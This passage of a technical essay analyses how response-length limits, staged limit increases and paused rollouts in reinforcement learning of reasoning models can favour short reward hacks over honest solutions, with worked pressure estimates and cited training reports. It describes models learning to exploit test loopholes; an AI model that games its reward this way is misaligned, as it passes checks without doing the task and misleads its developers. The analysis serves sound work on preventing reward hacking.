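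The cut-off rate can also fall without a higher limit. *Solvent* (2026) describes a model that plans how to synthesize molecules. Over 49 updates, its cut-off rate fell from 43.2% to 0.12%, its average response shrank from 22,900 tokens to 6,100, and its reward rose. Further training reversed these trends, so the developers kept the model from update 49. This account shows no sign of hacking, but the same three trends would appear if a short hack were taking over, so a developer still has to read some responses before deciding that the limit is no longer a problem.

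### Starting short and lengthening later

Many projects raise the limit during training instead of keeping it fixed. Luo, Tan and colleagues introduced this staged extension with DeepScaleR, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. The limit started at 8K tokens and rose to 16K at step 1,040 and 24K at step 1,520. According to the model card *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 33%, 38% and 43% in the three stages.

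The starting model had scored 28.8%, but another model card, *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, reports 22.9% accuracy at the start of the 8K stage. The limit presumably caused the difference. If so, only a hack that passed between about 23% and 29% of the time on such problems would have outperformed honest reasoning because of the limit. By the end of the stage, the model scored higher under the 8K limit than it originally had with more room, so such a hack would have lost its advantage.

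Liu, Yang and colleagues ran the most detailed test of a short first stage when they trained AceReason-Nemotron 1.1, a 7-billion-parameter model. During the 8K stage of its mathematics training, the average response length fell from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000 within 600 steps, and accuracy on AIME 2025 also fell. But the next stage went better than it did when the researchers skipped the 8K stage.

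| Length of the 8K stage | AIME 2025 before the 16K stage | After the 16K stage |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped | 48.4% | 51.8% |
| 1,200 steps | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| 1,600 steps | 46.5% | 56.7% |
| 2,300 steps | 46.8% | 54.8% |

Liu, Yang and colleagues suggest that the short limit forced the model to compress its reasoning. It had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model whose responses may have been too long and complex for it to reproduce well. The run that skipped the first stage levelled off at its lower score, so a lack of training steps probably doesn't explain the gap. But the 8K stage also used easier problems, and the published comparison doesn't include a run on those problems with a 16K limit, so some of the benefit could come from the problems.

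Other results support staging more as a way to save computation. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared a run that raised the limit from 8K to 16K with one that used 16K throughout. The staged run caught up in accuracy within about 500 steps of the increase, even though training had scored cut-off responses as failures. *MiroMind-M1* (2025) also scores cut-off responses as failures in its staged training, with the stated aim of making responses more concise.

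### Why some projects dropped the short stages

Two later reports found that a short first stage did lasting damage. *GLM-4.5* (2025) compared staged extension with a single 64K stage on a small experimental model. The staged run had an early drop in performance, which the report calls "irreversible", and ended lower than the single-stage run. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also went straight to 64K in *VibeThinker-3B*. Staging had helped their earlier 1.5-billion-parameter model, but in the new one, a stage that cut off many responses led to incomplete or overly short reasoning, and raising the limit afterwards didn't fully repair it.

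Both reports suggest that the starting model is the reason. GLM's starting model had already learned from examples to write responses of up to 64K tokens. Xu and colleagues had filtered their examples more strictly than before, and they suspect that the short limit, which used to remove useless reasoning, was now breaking up good reasoning. This is again the difference between a low and a high $c$. If they are right, a short limit harms accuracy most in the models where it also takes the most reward from honest solutions.

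Staged extension is still in use. Tang and colleagues trained a trillion-parameter model with a limit that started at 4K and doubled every 800 steps up to 64K. Their starting model had seen no examples of long reasoning and tended to write short responses, so the first limits probably cut off relatively few. When the limit rises before responses outgrow it, honest solutions should lose little reward at any stage. By contrast, Liu, Yang and colleagues put an 8K limit on a model that already often exceeded it.

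### Whether a hack learned early would persist

A short first stage can improve later accuracy, but the bias toward short hacks is also strongest in that stage. None of these projects counted hacks at each stage, so we can only infer whether hacks learned under a short limit persist after the limit is raised.

In the simplified model from earlier, where a share $x$ of rollouts are hacks, the pressure towards hacking is $x(1-x)$ times the difference in average reward between hacks and honest solutions. That difference is +0.10 when the limit cuts off half of the honest solutions and −0.14 when it cuts off a tenth. If hacks grow from a tenth of rollouts to half during the first stage, the pressure after the limit is raised is −0.035, which is stronger against hacking than the initial +0.009 was in favor of it. The model should then unlearn the hack fairly quickly. But if hacks have reached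 99% of rollouts, the pressure is only −0.0014, because honest solutions are so rare that only about 8% of groups of eight rollouts would contain one.

The hack may also improve before the limit is raised. Training reinforces the versions that pass, so a model that hacks often could raise the hack's pass rate from 40% to 60%. Honest solutions earn 0.54 under the higher limit, so the hack would stay ahead unless they had improved as well.

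A first stage is probably long enough for this to happen. DeepScaleR trained for 1,040 steps at the 8K limit, while the model in the intervention benchmark learned to exploit its loophole within about 100 steps. However, that was a different model, and its hack was unusually effective.

Changes in response length give mixed evidence about whether early habits last. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), the predecessor of version 1.1, the average response grew from 4,000 tokens to about 6,500 within 500 steps of the increase to 16K, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62%. That model's brevity didn't last once longer solutions earned more reward, but the models in *GLM-4.5* and *VibeThinker-3B* didn't fully recover. A reliable hack could be harder to remove than brevity, since a model that already passes every time gets no extra reward for solving the problem.

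### Easy problems and mathematics first

Developers can reduce this risk by choosing problems for the short stage that can be solved well under the length limit. Liu, Yang and colleagues used an 8K limit and problems that DeepSeek-R1 mostly solved in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. Liu, Liu and colleagues found in *Tricks or Traps?* that models often wrote more when training on harder problems.

Models also solve easy problems honestly more often, so a hack has to be more reliable to outcompete honest solutions. But this protection is incomplete, because the model being trained may write much more than the model developers used to judge the problems. At the start of this easy stage, 30% of outputs in AceReason-Nemotron 1.1 exceeded 8K. Deng and colleagues found that starting with easy problems often made hacking begin earlier, but their length limit never changed. In a staged run, the limit rises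 as the problems get harder, which should leave more honest solutions to compete with the hack.

The order in which subjects are introduced may matter as much. Liu, Yang and colleagues trained only on mathematics under the 8K and 16K limits and added programming at 24K. They did this for stability, but it also meant the model never trained on exploitable tests under the tightest limits. DeepCoder-14B, by contrast, trained on programming from the start, first at 16K and then at 32K.

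A developer can also train for fewer steps at the short limit. In the table above, 2,300 steps at 8K gave no better result after the second stage than 1,200 did, so the extra steps only prolonged exposure to the short limit. Another option is to leave cut-off responses out of the update, which Liu, Yang and colleagues found helped accuracy most at 8K.

### What a long limit costs

The simplest way to avoid a biased first stage is to start with a high limit, but this can take much more compute. Luo and colleagues estimated that training their small model at 32K tokens or more would take at least 70,000 A100 GPU-hours, compared with the 3,800 they used. Shorter limits explain only part of that difference, because the estimate also assumed about 8,000 steps, several times more than DeepScaleR had taken when it entered its last stage.

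Raising the limit increases waiting time more than it increases the total amount of text. Suppose the average response is 5,000 tokens and 30% of responses reach an 8K limit. If a 16K limit lets those responses run for another 4,000 tokens on average, the model writes 24% more text. But the longest response can double in length, and in a synchronous system the update can't start until that response finishes. Gholipour and colleagues found that generating rollouts took 49% of a training step on an ordinary workload and 58% on one with longer reasoning.

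Very long responses can also destabilize training. The software that generates rollouts and the software that updates the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Tang and colleagues found that very long responses greatly widened this gap, so they retrained the original model on shortened correct responses before continuing.

Giving a high limit only to the problems that need it takes less compute than raising the limit for every problem. In their last stage, Tang and colleagues sorted problems into three levels of difficulty with limits of 4K, 16K and 64K, and told the model which level applied. This should reduce the bias on hard problems, where a uniform limit would cut off honest solutions most often. Accuracy fell slightly, with the model scoring 91.4% on AIME 2026 in its highest mode, compared with 93.2% before this stage. Tang and colleagues attribute the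 loss partly to interference from training at the shorter lengths. The method also depends on sorting the problems correctly, because training on a hard problem with a 4K limit would favour short hacks more than training on it with a uniform 16K limit.

Another way to save computation is to stop only the responses that look likely to fail. Gholipour and colleagues describe a method called ESPO that does this and counts the stopped responses as failures. It cut token use by more than 20% and scored 46.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 42.4% for stopping responses at random at the same rate. ESPO's developers estimate a 2.7% risk of stopping a response that would have succeeded. If the system stopped a fifth of honest solutions and 2.7% of those would have passed, the average score of honest solutions would fall by about half a percentage point, far too little for most hacks to score higher.

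### Pausing long rollouts and resuming them later

A developer can allow long responses without delaying each update until they finish. In a partial rollout, the system pauses an unfinished response, saves it and continues it in a later training step. *APRIL* (2025) traces the term to the technical report on Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Gholipour and colleagues credit the technique with making training at 128K tokens practical for Kimi. APRIL's version starts more responses than the update requires, stops when enough have finished and saves the rest for later steps.

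A response that is paused at the end of a step doesn't count as a failure. If the system writes up to 10,000 tokens of a response per step, an honest solution of 30,000 tokens finishes in the third step and the verifier grades it normally. The cut-off rate then depends on the total length allowed, not on how much the system can generate in one step.

Short hacks still finish before longer honest solutions when the limit is raised. This does not affect their relative reward if the trainer waits for every response in a group before computing advantages. But if the trainer uses responses as soon as they finish, the first updates contain a disproportionate share of hacks, and the honest solutions finish too late to lower the hacks' advantage.

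Pausing also means that several versions of the model may write one response. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) records which version wrote each token and the token's probability at the time, then uses this to correct the update. Some systems instead leave the older segments out of the loss. That would remove two thirds of the honest 30,000-token solution from the update but none of a 500-token hack, so training would reinforce less of the solution even though the verifier gives both the same reward.

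Some systems also discard responses that take too long, which itself acts as a length limit. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) describes the training of another trillion-parameter model, in which the system deletes any response still unfinished after a set number of training steps. If the system deleted everything unfinished after three steps of 10,000 tokens each, no honest solution longer than 30,000 tokens would earn a reward. Deletion doesn't penalize these solutions either, so the effect resembles overlong filtering with a finished-only baseline.
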